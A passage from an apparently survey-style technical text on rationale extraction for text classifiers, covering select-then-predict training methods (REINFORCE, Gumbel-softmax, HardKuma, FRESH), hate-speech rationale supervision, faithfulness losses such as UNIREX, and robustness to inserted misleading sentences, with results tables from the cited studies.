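Training uses no human rationales. The selector learns only from how well the predictor does with the selected words. Some later versions, such as the one in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), fix in advance what share of the text to select.

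### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program calculates how a tiny change would affect the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A random mask breaks this calculation. Suppose the selector gives "superb" a probability of 0.60. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the word if the number is below 0.60. If the draw is 0.35, the word stays in, as it would at a probability of 0.61. The predictor's input and the loss are therefore the same at both probabilities, and the selector gets a gradient of zero. For a few draws, the tiny change would flip the word from out to in, but then the loss jumps and has no slope.

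The average loss over all masks changes smoothly with the probabilities, but computing it exactly is impractical because a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks. A beer review of average length (145 words) has more than 10⁴³.

Lei and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient of the average from a few sampled masks. It relies on the fact that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p:

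∂/∂θ Σ_z cost(z) p(z|x) = Σ_z cost(z) p(z|x) ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ = E_z [cost(z) ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ]

The cost enters this formula as a plain number, so no gradient has to pass through the mask to reach the selector. The estimate is right on average but noisy. For example, the selector might keep the only word of a one-word text with probability p = 0.5. If the cost is 0.01 with the word and 0.05 without it, the true gradient with respect to p is −0.04, and training should raise p. When the sampled mask keeps the word, REINFORCE returns 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, which lowers p. When the mask drops it, the estimate is −0.05 / 0.5 = −0.10, which raises p. The two estimates average to −0.04, but half the samples push p in the wrong direction. In a real review, all the words share one cost, so a useful word can also lose probability because the selector chose badly on other words.

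A popular alternative, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1:

m = σ((log(p / (1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀) / τ)

Here σ is the same squashing function as in CAML's output, g₁ and g₀ are random numbers from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The randomness no longer depends on the selector, so once the program has drawn g₁ and g₀, m changes smoothly with p. With p = 0.6 and g₁ − g₀ = 0.5, m is 0.71 at a temperature of 1 and 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1. The probability that m exceeds one half is p, the same as the probability that the original method would have kept the word. But m is never exactly 0, so every word still reaches the predictor during training, at least weakly, unless the program rounds m.

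Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, developed a distribution that allows exact zeros and still has usable gradients. They called it HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution on which they based it. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. The program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

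k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l)k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first line gives a number between 0 and 1. The second stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, for example from l = −0.1 to r = 1.1, and the third sets every negative t to 0 and every t above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, the word disappears with probability 0.157, enters at full strength with probability 0.206, and otherwise enters at partial strength. Partial values let gradients through to a and b.

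The probability of an exact zero also has a simple formula, 1 − (1 − (−l / (r − l))ᵃ)ᵇ. The training program can therefore calculate the expected number of selected words and adjust the length penalty until the model selects a target share of the text. When Bastings and colleagues tried the same adjustment with REINFORCE, training became unstable, and the selector sometimes kept every word.

An ordinary length penalty always favors selecting less. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replaced it with a penalty for departing from a target rate π in either direction:

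E_m [−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ KL(p(mⱼ|x) ‖ π)

Their model selects whole sentences, so mⱼ indicates whether sentence j is in the rationale, and m ⊙ x is the text with the other sentences blanked out. The first term is the prediction loss. The second, a KL divergence, is zero when the probability of selecting a sentence equals π. For π = 0.2, it is 0.22 for a sentence the model never selects and 1.61 for one it always selects. This objective is based on the information bottleneck principle mentioned in the title, that a rationale should contain little information about the text beyond what the label requires.

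Paranjape and colleagues found REINFORCE unstable and trained their model with Gumbel-softmax instead. On MultiRC, with a target of 25 percent of the sentences, their model selected 26 percent, while a model with an ordinary length penalty that applied only above the target selected 11 percent. Using less text still reduced accuracy somewhat on FEVER, where F1 was 84.7, compared with 89.5 for a model that used the full text.

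In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) avoided sampling. They ran the classifier on each candidate rationale separately and trained the model to give high scores to the candidates that solved the task best.

### Results on beer reviews

To test whether the selector found the right text, Lei and colleagues used 994 beer reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspects it described. They measured precision, the share of selected words that fell in a sentence about the aspect in question.

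Ratings for different aspects of a beer are strongly correlated, at 63.5 percent on average. A model trained on ordinary reviews could therefore predict the appearance rating partly from praise for the smell. To prevent this, the researchers built a separate training set for each aspect, with 80,000 to 90,000 reviews whose ratings were less correlated. They left out taste because its ratings were still too strongly correlated with the overall score.

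| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Lei and colleagues, selector with dependent choices | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| HardKuma | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

All four methods selected similar amounts of text, 13 or 14 percent for appearance and 7 percent for the other two aspects. The selectors were clearly better than attention at finding sentences on the right topic. But precision doesn't measure whether they found all the relevant words, and a neutral word in the right sentence counts as much as "delicious". Filtering the training data also matters, because on unfiltered reviews a selector that picked praise for the smell to predict the appearance rating would have low precision even if the predictor depended on that praise.

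In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues tested whether the rationales were sufficient for finding similar questions on the technical forum AskUbuntu. The model selected parts of each question, and the selected words were used for the search. Mean average precision, which measures how high the relevant questions rank in the results, was 54.6 with about 12 percent of the words, 53.0 with the full body of the question, and 60.0 with the title alone. Some of the selected fragments were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but are very useful for recognizing the same problem.

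### Unstable training and a simpler alternative

Results were much less reliable on other datasets. DeYoung and colleagues trained their own version of the 2016 model on all seven ERASER datasets. Trained on labels alone, the model had a token F1 of 0.322 on Movie Reviews and 0.379 on e-SNLI, but 0 on the other five. A score of 0 means that the model selected either nothing or only words that no annotator had marked. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the failures on MultiRC and CoS-E to REINFORCE.

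A developer who checked only the classification scores would not have noticed the problem. On FEVER, the label-only model had a classification F1 of 0.718, while the same model trained with human rationales had a classification F1 of 0.719 and a token F1 of 0.234.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, had similar trouble. Both the 2016 model and a variant of HardKuma tended to select either the whole text or none of it. Their alternative, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), trains the networks separately:

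1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score each token's importance to this classifier, using attention or gradients, and keep the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
3. Train a new classifier, the predictor, only on the text kept in step 2.

The first classifier and the new predictor are trained separately, so no gradient has to pass through a mask. The guarantee holds even if the importance scores explain the first classifier poorly, because the final label comes from the new predictor, which receives only the selected text.

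The table gives the average classification F1 for the best version of each method, with the lowest and highest results from repeated training runs in brackets. Jain and colleagues based all the models on BERT or closely related models.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training with REINFORCE | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
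| AG News (topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

On SST, joint training scored anywhere from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random starting values, while FRESH's scores hardly varied. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to joint training, because Jain and colleagues forced every model to select a fixed share of each text at test time. A predictor that had adapted to very long or very short selections then received selections of a different length.

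They also asked people to guess the label of 100 texts from the rationale alone, with three people judging each text. For film reviews, the guesses were right 92 percent of the time with continuous passages from FRESH, 84 percent with random passages of the same length and 99 percent with human rationales. Readers can tell the verdict from almost any third of a film review, so a correct guess is weak evidence that the rationale is good. On MultiRC, where the answer is usually in particular sentences, the figures were 69 percent for FRESH, 65 percent for random passages and 87 percent for human rationales.

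FRESH also works with other importance scores. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports that a FRESH predictor using rationales from DeepLift, a post-hoc attribution method, reached an F1 of 97.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.9 for a model that read the full reviews.

### What the architecture guarantees

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the words in the rationale. If the mask stays the same, replacing any or all of the unselected words would not change the label. Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023) call this "certification of exclusion" in *You Only Forward Once* and credit the idea to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021). Attention weights and post-hoc attribution cannot provide this guarantee.

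The mask can change, though, because the selector reads the whole text, so excluded words can still influence the label. Deleting "drags" from the running example may lead the selector to choose different words, and the label may change even though "drags" was not in the rationale. A selector could even infer from the full review that the verdict is negative and pass on only a negative phrase, leaving the predictor nothing to decide. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues for this reason that these models are less interpretable than their popularity suggests. The selector is supposed to choose words without bias and leave the prediction to the second network, but its own process remains unexplained. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for FRESH, which does not explain why it selected a particular rationale. In the extreme case, called collusion, the choice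 of tokens conveys the label regardless of what they mean.

The guarantee also does not mean that the predictor used every word in the rationale. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the 2016 design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification, but the predictor may ignore some of them. In the running example, it could rely entirely on "superb" and ignore "but". A reader can rule out "drags" as a direct source of the label, but cannot conclude that the word "but" contributed to it.

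Even the exclusion of unselected text depends on how a developer implements the mask. HardKuma multiplies unselected word vectors by zero and leaves the zeros in place, so the predictor still receives the text's length and the positions of the selected words. A transformer's final vectors mix information from many tokens, so masking only those vectors would let unselected text affect the prediction. Paranjape and colleagues therefore apply their mask at every layer of the predictor.

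DeYoung and colleagues call models that select text before classifying it "inherently faithful" if the selector and predictor are independent, and report only how well their rationales agree with human ones. That is reasonable if the question is which words the predictor received, but it doesn't show how much the excluded words influenced the label through the selector.

Some developers give up the guarantee in exchange for better agreement with human rationales. Jiang and colleagues built a model that reads the full text in its early layers, then removes tokens in later ones and presents those that remain as the rationale. On beer and hotel reviews, the model improved token F1 by up to 18.4 percent over earlier methods. But by the time it removes a token, the vectors of the remaining tokens may already contain information from that token.

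### Misleading text in the input

Because the predictor receives only the rationale, a good selector should protect it from irrelevant or misleading text. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tests this by adding one sentence to each input without changing the correct label, such as adding "The tea looks horrible" to a positive review of a beer's appearance. The paper compares an ordinary BERT classifier with two select-then-predict models, VIB (the bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues) and SPECTRA (which selects text by solving an optimization problem, without random sampling).

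Inserting random words or unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered the scores by only one or two points, but inserting sentences written to mislead lowered them much more. The table shows accuracy before and after the misleading sentences were added, except for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, where it shows F1.

| Dataset | Full-text model | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
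| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the attack lowered the select-then-predict models' scores less than the full-text model's on four of the five tasks. This is partly because the select-then-predict models often started with lower scores. After the attack, all three models scored about 63 percent on MultiRC, and the full-text model was still the best on SQuAD. Both select-then-predict models finished far ahead of the full-text model only on beer reviews.

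The hotel results show why the protection can fail. VIB's selector included the adjective 98.5 percent of the time when the added sentence said that a car was "dirty" or "clean", compared with half the time when the car was "old" or "new". The selector had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

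Training on human rationales did not help. A version of VIB trained this way on MultiRC selected the misleading sentence 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 35.8 percent for the label-only version, and lost more accuracy. Chen and colleagues had more success with a more direct method. They inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and trained the selector to leave them out. On FEVER, this raised VIB's accuracy under attack from 82.6 to 87.0 percent, even though the attack sentences were quite different from those inserted during training.

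These experiments also show that readers have good reason to doubt a label when the highlight includes an irrelevant sentence. On FEVER, when the misleading sentence came first, VIB was right 91.1 percent of the time if its rationale contained the correct evidence but not the misleading sentence, and 73.6 percent of the time if it contained the misleading sentence but not the correct evidence.

A correct label can come with a useless highlight, too. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) searched for text insertions that change the rationale but not the label, and found them for all five models tested, including the 2016 design and VIB. The selectors picked more punctuation, inserted text and other meaningless tokens, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. Replacing a smaller recurrent encoder with BERT did not solve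 the problem, and neither did human rationales or training that had made the labels more robust. The predictor still received only the highlighted tokens, so exclusion held, but the highlights no longer gave a reader any sensible reason for the label.

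## Training one model on labels and human rationales together

Select-then-predict models usually learn from labels alone. A multi-task model also learns from texts in which people have marked their rationales. Its encoder feeds two small output layers. The label output computes a probability for each class, often from a single vector that summarizes the text. The rationale output computes, for every token, the probability that a person would mark it:

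pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the encoder's vector for token t, and w and b are learned. If z*ₜ is 1 for the tokens that the annotator marked and 0 for the others, a typical training loss is

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

L_label = −log p(y | x)

L_rationale = −(1/n) Σₜ [z*ₜ log pₜ + (1 − z*ₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

λ sets how much mistakes about the rationale count compared with mistakes about the label. In the running example, the person marked "superb" but not "but". If the rationale output gives "superb" a probability of 0.90 and "but" a probability of 0.60, "superb" adds 0.11 to the sum and "but" adds 0.92. Training therefore pushes the probability of "but" down, whether or not the label output depends on that word.

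Each output layer learns only from its own loss, while the encoder learns from both, so its vectors have to serve both tasks.

*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl, 2026) applies this design to tweets about natural disasters. The model reads a tweet's text and image together, sorts the tweet into one of five classes, such as infrastructure damage or rescue effort, and marks the words that support the class. Most words in a tweet are outside the human rationale, so a model could get a fairly low loss by marking nothing. To prevent this, the researchers gave the rarer kind of token more weight. In a 20-token tweet with five tokens in the human rationale, each of those five counts 4 times and each of the others 1.33 times.

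They set λ to 0.09. Even with this weight, the rationale loss starts out larger than the classification loss, because it is summed over tokens rather than averaged. An untrained model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a rationale loss of 27.7 on such a tweet, or 2.5 after weighting, compared with a classification loss of 1.6 for an untrained guess among five classes. The trained model's token F1 was 0.826, while GPT-4, given one example in its instructions, reached 0.552.

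### Penalizing the classifier's own scores

The same annotations can be used without adding a rationale output. The developer takes the attention weights or attribution scores of an ordinary classifier and penalizes them for differing from the human mask:

L = L_label + λ · Φ(r̂, z*)

Here r̂ contains the classifier's scores for the tokens, and Φ measures how far they are from the mask. Hartmann and Sonntag describe this as the dominant way of learning from highlights. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared six choices of Φ. One is the mean squared error, (1/n) Σₜ (r̂ₜ − z*ₜ)². Another, called order loss, only requires every marked token to score at least as high as the highest-scoring unmarked one. If m is the highest score among the unmarked tokens, then

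Φ_order = Σ over marked t of (min(r̂ₜ / m − 1, 0))²

With m = 0.5, a marked token with a score of 0.7 incurs no penalty, and one with a score of 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.04. This is less strict than pushing every marked token's score toward 1, which helps when annotators have marked some words that do not matter.

The two approaches change different parts of the model. In a multi-task model, the label output does not use the rationale output, so deleting the rationale output after training would leave every label unchanged. A penalty on attention changes weights used to compute the label, and a penalty on gradients changes how strongly the label responds to small changes in each token's vector. Hartmann and Sonntag cite one direct comparison, in which multi-task learning needed more training examples than the penalty and classified slightly less well.

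### HateXplain

Hate-speech detection is a natural test for both approaches, because classifiers often treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate. A penalty for relying on the wrong words might correct this. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the communities it targeted. For posts labelled hateful or offensive, two or three workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, about 5.5 tokens in an average post of 23.

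The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's α was 0.46, and the researchers left out 919 posts that the three workers had each labeled differently.

Mathew and colleagues turned these highlights into a training target for attention by averaging the workers' masks and applying a softmax. Suppose all three workers marked the second word of a four-word post, and two of them marked the third. The averages are 0, 1, 0.67 and 0, and a plain softmax gives 0.15, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.15, which leaves a lot of weight on the unmarked words. The researchers therefore divided the averages by a temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.2, the weights become 0.01, 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01. For normal posts, which have no highlights, the target was equal weight on every word.

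They then multiplied the cross-entropy between the model's attention and this target by λ = 100 and added it to the label loss. They trained two models this way: a bidirectional recurrent network (BiRNN) with a single attention layer, and BERT, which has twelve layers of twelve attention heads, each with its own attention weights. BERT computes the label from the final vector of a marker at the start of each text, so the researchers trained the marker's attention in the last layer.

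The table compares models trained on labels alone with models also trained on human rationales. Each model's rationale is its five highest-scoring tokens. Subgroup AUC, which measures bias, is the probability that a model rates a random hateful or offensive post as more toxic than a random normal post when both mention a given community. The researchers combined the scores for ten communities, giving extra weight to the lowest scores.

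| Model | Source of the scores | Accuracy | Subgroup AUC | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, labels only | Attention | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN, with human rationales | Attention | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, with human rationales | Attention | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
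| BERT, labels only | LIME | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, with human rationales | LIME | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The gains in accuracy are under one percentage point, which could be chance with about 1,900 test posts. Subgroup AUC improved more, and it did so in both models. But results varied between communities, and the best model's AUC was only about 0.7 for posts about Asians.

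For the BiRNN, training on human rationales made the attention much more plausible, but comprehensiveness stayed the same and sufficiency got slightly worse. The highlights moved toward the words people chose, but there was no sign that the label depended on those words more than before. For BERT, the attention surprisingly became less plausible, even though training had pushed it toward the words people had marked. When Mathew and colleagues varied λ, higher values improved classification and plausibility but lowered comprehensiveness.

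*Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) argues that these models often give neighbouring words very different weights when the weights should be similar. Its model has a second recurrent layer that predicts the rationale alongside the layer that predicts the label, and the paper reports better detection, better explanations and less bias. Smoother highlights are easier to read and may match human marks better, since people tend to mark phrases. But networks don't necessarily rely on neighbouring words to a similar degree.

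### Supervising one attention head

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, had more success with BERT's attention. They trained the start marker's attention in just one head, the one numbered 7 in layer 8. A word belongs to the human mask if at least half of the annotators marked it. With aₜ for the head's attention weights, normalized to add up to 1, the loss is

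L = L_label + α · (1/n) Σₜ (aₜ − z*ₜ)²

with α = 10. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts. It cannot reach zero when people marked several words, because the weights add up to 1. With five marked words, the best the head can do is to put 0.2 on each.

On HateXplain, the penalty raised the head's token F1 from 0.122 to 0.651. Precision was 0.937, so people had also marked almost every word the model marked. Accuracy was 0.696, about the same as for Mathew and colleagues' BERT models. It rose to 0.814 when Eilertsen and colleagues removed 335 test posts whose labels they considered inconsistent. They had found these posts by analysing the model's predictions, so a large increase is not surprising.

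The effect on bias is harder to interpret. Subgroup AUC was 0.714, well below the 0.762 of Mathew and colleagues' label-only BERT. But it stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 as Eilertsen and colleagues varied α from 0 to 100, so the penalty is unlikely to have caused the lower score.

The paper describes the resulting rationales as more faithful and closer to human ones, but the evidence for faithfulness is mixed. Sufficiency improved to −0.013, while comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly lower than for the attention of a BERT trained on labels alone. The contrast between plausibility and faithfulness is sharper on a Portuguese dataset of 7,000 posts. The supervised head had a higher token F1 than LIME applied to the same type of encoder without the penalty (0.745 against 0.670), but a much lower comprehensiveness (0.454 against 0.909). Removing LIME's less plausible rationales therefore affected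 the predictions more, though the two methods may have removed different amounts of text.

Two of the paper's own examples show how such highlights can mislead. One post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, and annotators labelled it hate speech. The trained head focused on the metaphor, as the annotators had. The probability of "hate speech" rose from 7 to 39 percent, but the model still labelled the post "offensive", at 60 percent, so the highlight supported a label that the model did not give. In a friendly post that contained a reclaimed slur, the head put 99 percent of its attention on the slur. The model correctly labelled the post "normal", although a moderator who saw only the highlight would have expected the model to flag it.

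Eilertsen and colleagues also found that the choice of head and of layer between 6 and 11 hardly mattered. They present this as a strength of the method, but it also suggests that the classifier can label text without the supervised head. The other 143 of BERT's 144 heads can still pass any information to the label.

### What human rationales do for the classifier

Training on human rationales might produce a better classifier even if the highlights are unreliable as explanations. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset and evaluating on others. For sentiment, they trained on sentences from film reviews (SST) and tested on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and full-length film reviews. For inference between two sentences, they trained on e-SNLI, which consists of image captions, and tested on MNLI, which covers many kinds of written and spoken text.

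The table shows accuracy for sentiment and macro-F1 for inference. Both penalties use input-times-gradient scores, each the product of a token's vector and the gradient of the output with respect to that vector.

| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Movie Reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Penalty, mean absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
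| Penalty, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

On familiar sentiment data, the penalties made almost no difference. On unfamiliar data, the mean absolute error penalty raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. Order loss gave the largest gain on MNLI but lowered accuracy on all three unfamiliar sentiment datasets, so a developer cannot assume that any penalty will help. The label-only results on Movie Reviews varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

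A likely explanation is that the penalty discourages shortcuts that work only in the training data. Joshi and colleagues tested this with contrast sets, which are texts that people have edited slightly to change the correct label. The label-only sentiment model lost 3.3 points on the edited texts, and the model with the mean-absolute-error penalty lost 1.3.

The annotations can also be quick to collect. Crowd workers needed about 110 seconds to highlight the reasons for a known label and 141 seconds to label a new text. Starting from 1,000 labelled texts, about half an hour of highlighting improved results on unfamiliar data as much as 24 hours of labelling did. But the benefit of highlighting alone levelled off, and when more than about five hours were available, collecting new texts with both labels and highlights worked better.

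Careful highlighting may not be necessary. Joshi and colleagues replaced the human rationales with a mask that marked every word found in general lists of sentiment words. Accuracy on Movie Reviews was 95.8 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for human rationales in the same experiment. The lists did worse than human rationales on contrast sets, so the human rationales contain some useful information that the lists lack. But much of the gain seems to come from directing the model toward words that express sentiment in any kind of review, rather than from teaching it a person's reasons for a particular label.

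Developers also need to check that the penalty has an effect. With the usual scaling of the scores, the penalty term hardly fell during training, and Joshi and colleagues warn that small accuracy gains can then be due to lucky random seeds. They solved the problem by multiplying the scores by 100 before converting them to values between 0 and 1.

These gains are evidence that a penalty can change what a classifier relies on overall, but not that any particular highlight is faithful. They also come from penalties on the classifier's own scores, not from a separate rationale output.

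### Two accurate outputs with nothing in common

The main weakness of a multi-task model is that the label output has access to the whole text, while the rationale output learns only which words annotators tend to mark. Suppose the encoder gives every token two numbers. The first, aₜ, is 1 for words that annotators usually mark, such as "superb", and 0 for all others. The second, bₜ, is 1 for a high rating such as "8/10", −1 for a low one such as "2/10", and 0 for everything else. The two outputs are

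pₜ = σ(6aₜ − 3)

p(positive) = σ(3 Σₜ bₜ)

For a review that contains "superb" and "8/10", the rationale output gives "superb" a probability of 0.95 and every other token 0.05. The label output gives "positive" a probability of 0.95. Both losses are low, and the highlight looks sensible. Deleting "superb" does not change the label. Replacing "8/10" with "2/10" lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.05, but the highlight stays on "superb".

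A shared encoder can store the information for labels separately from the information for rationales, as it does in the example. A BERT vector has 768 numbers, so there is plenty of room for both. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, also consider it possible that a large model learns both tasks well without relying on shared information. Joint training does plausibly tend to make both outputs use what the encoder learns about important words, since reusing information is often the easiest way to lower both losses.

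Researchers trained T5, a language model, to produce a label and a written explanation, then looked for signs of a connection between the two. In one test, they added noise to the input and checked whether the labels and explanations got worse at similar noise levels. In the other, they used gradients to check whether the same input words influenced both. Both tests found signs of a connection, for common-sense questions and for inference between sentences.

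Training on labels also made the explanations more informative. A separate network, given an explanation and the answer choices but not the question, picked the correct answer 62 percent of the time when the explanations came from the joint model, and 53 percent of the time when they came from a model never trained on labels.

This is some evidence for the reply, but Wiegreffe and colleagues present the association between labels and explanations as necessary for faithfulness, not sufficient. Two separate networks might also both get worse when the input becomes noisy. The case for a connection is also weaker for a typical token-level rationale output, because it does not receive the predicted label, whereas T5 generates its explanation from both the input and the predicted label.

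### Adding faithfulness to the loss

If joint training does not make rationales faithful by itself, a developer can include faithfulness in the loss. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained a classifier and a rationale output with four terms:

L = L_label + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

L_plaus is the familiar token-by-token loss against human rationales. The two new terms resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Write C(x) for −log p(y | x), the label loss on text x, and r for the current rationale. Then

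L_comp = max(−m, C(x) − C(x without r)) + m

L_suff = max(−m, C(r) − C(x)) + m

where the margin m, which can differ between the two terms, stops training from increasing the gap forever. In the running example, the probability of "positive" is 0.90 on the full review and 0.60 without the rationale. With m = 1, L_comp is 0.59. If the first probability stays at 0.90, L_comp reaches zero once the second has fallen to 0.33.

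The rationale consists of the top-scoring tokens, and gradients cannot pass through this yes-or-no choice. The rationale output therefore learns only from human marks, and the faithfulness terms train the classifier to depend on the selected tokens. UNIREX makes a rationale more faithful mainly by changing the classifier to fit it. This is reasonable if the developer wants a classifier that uses the same words as people, but the rationale does not describe how an ordinary classifier would have decided.

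Chan and colleagues tried both a shared encoder and separate encoders for the two tasks. The table gives results on SST. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scores rank human-marked tokens above the others, with 100 as the maximum. Integrated gradients is a post-hoc method that adds up gradients between an empty input and the actual text.

| Rationale and training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AUPRC | Accuracy |
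|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, faithfulness terms only | 0.292 | 0.171 | 48.1 | 93.0 |
| Human rationales used directly, faithfulness terms only | 0.232 | 0.249 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Separate encoders, all terms | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Shared encoder, all terms | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7 |
| Shared encoder, without L_suff | 0.350 | 0.310 | 82.8 | 93.6 |
| Shared encoder, without L_comp | 0.166 | 0.152 | 83.7 | 94.2 |

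Training for faithfulness alone left the rationales about as far from human ones as random scores, which had an AUPRC of 44.9. Adding human rationales raised AUPRC above 80 without reducing faithfulness or accuracy. Both faithfulness terms are useful, since leaving either out made the corresponding score much worse, as the last two rows show. Across five datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9 percent on a combined score for accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness. This score depends on which methods are compared, because it sets the worst to 0 and the best to 1 on each measure. UNIREX also has an advantage on faithfulness, because its training targets closely resemble the test scores.

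The results only weakly support the idea that a shared encoder links the label and rationale outputs. Sharing improved sufficiency but slightly lowered comprehensiveness, by an amount well within the variation between runs. Making the rationale output larger raised AUPRC from 82.6 to 84.5 but worsened sufficiency from 0.113 to 0.154. A larger rationale output may imitate annotators better without relying on the information the label output uses. Even when Chan and colleagues used the human rationales themselves and trained the classifier to depend on them, the rationales were less faithful than integrated gradients.

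Human rationales support the correct label, so a model trained on them learns to mark evidence for that label even when it predicts another. Chan and colleagues showed five people highlighted sentences and asked them to guess whether each model had predicted positive or negative. For A2R+P, a select-then-predict model also trained on human rationales, the guesses matched the prediction only 41 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for UNIREX with separate encoders. A2R+P's highlights agreed well with human ones, but its predictions were often wrong, so the highlights pointed readers to the label it had not predicted.

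A stricter remedy is to remove the text outside the rationale, as Jain and colleagues do in FRESH. Nguyen and colleagues combine this with multi-task training. Their first network marks the rationale. They then replace all other words with asterisks and blur the unmarked parts of the image, and a second network predicts the final class from what remains. The second network's macro-F1 was 0.822, close to the 0.834 of the best competing model, which used the full tweet and gave no rationale. As in ExPred, the first network also predicts a label, but this prediction is used only to improve the rationales during training.

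## ExPred and other pipelines that classify from the rationale alone

*Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey of methods for explaining search systems, defines a pipeline as a model whose selector and predictor learn separately. The tweet classifier of Nguyen and colleagues fits this definition. So does FRESH, but it takes its rationales from an ordinary classifier's importance scores, whereas the selector in most pipelines learns from human rationales. In either case, the predictor labels the text from the selected words alone.

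### One model picks sentences and another classifies them

According to the survey, the first such pipeline came from Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. They hired doctors to write roughly 10,000 questions on trial reports, such as whether infliximab reduced menstrual pain compared with a placebo. The doctors also answered the questions and marked the passages that support the answers. The Evidence Inference dataset in ERASER comes from this work.

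The first network in the pipeline, a GRU (a type of recurrent network), turns each sentence into a vector and predicts whether the sentence contains evidence. In the better of two versions, it also receives the question, because a sentence about pain is irrelevant to a question about blood pressure. A second network answers the question from the selected sentences.

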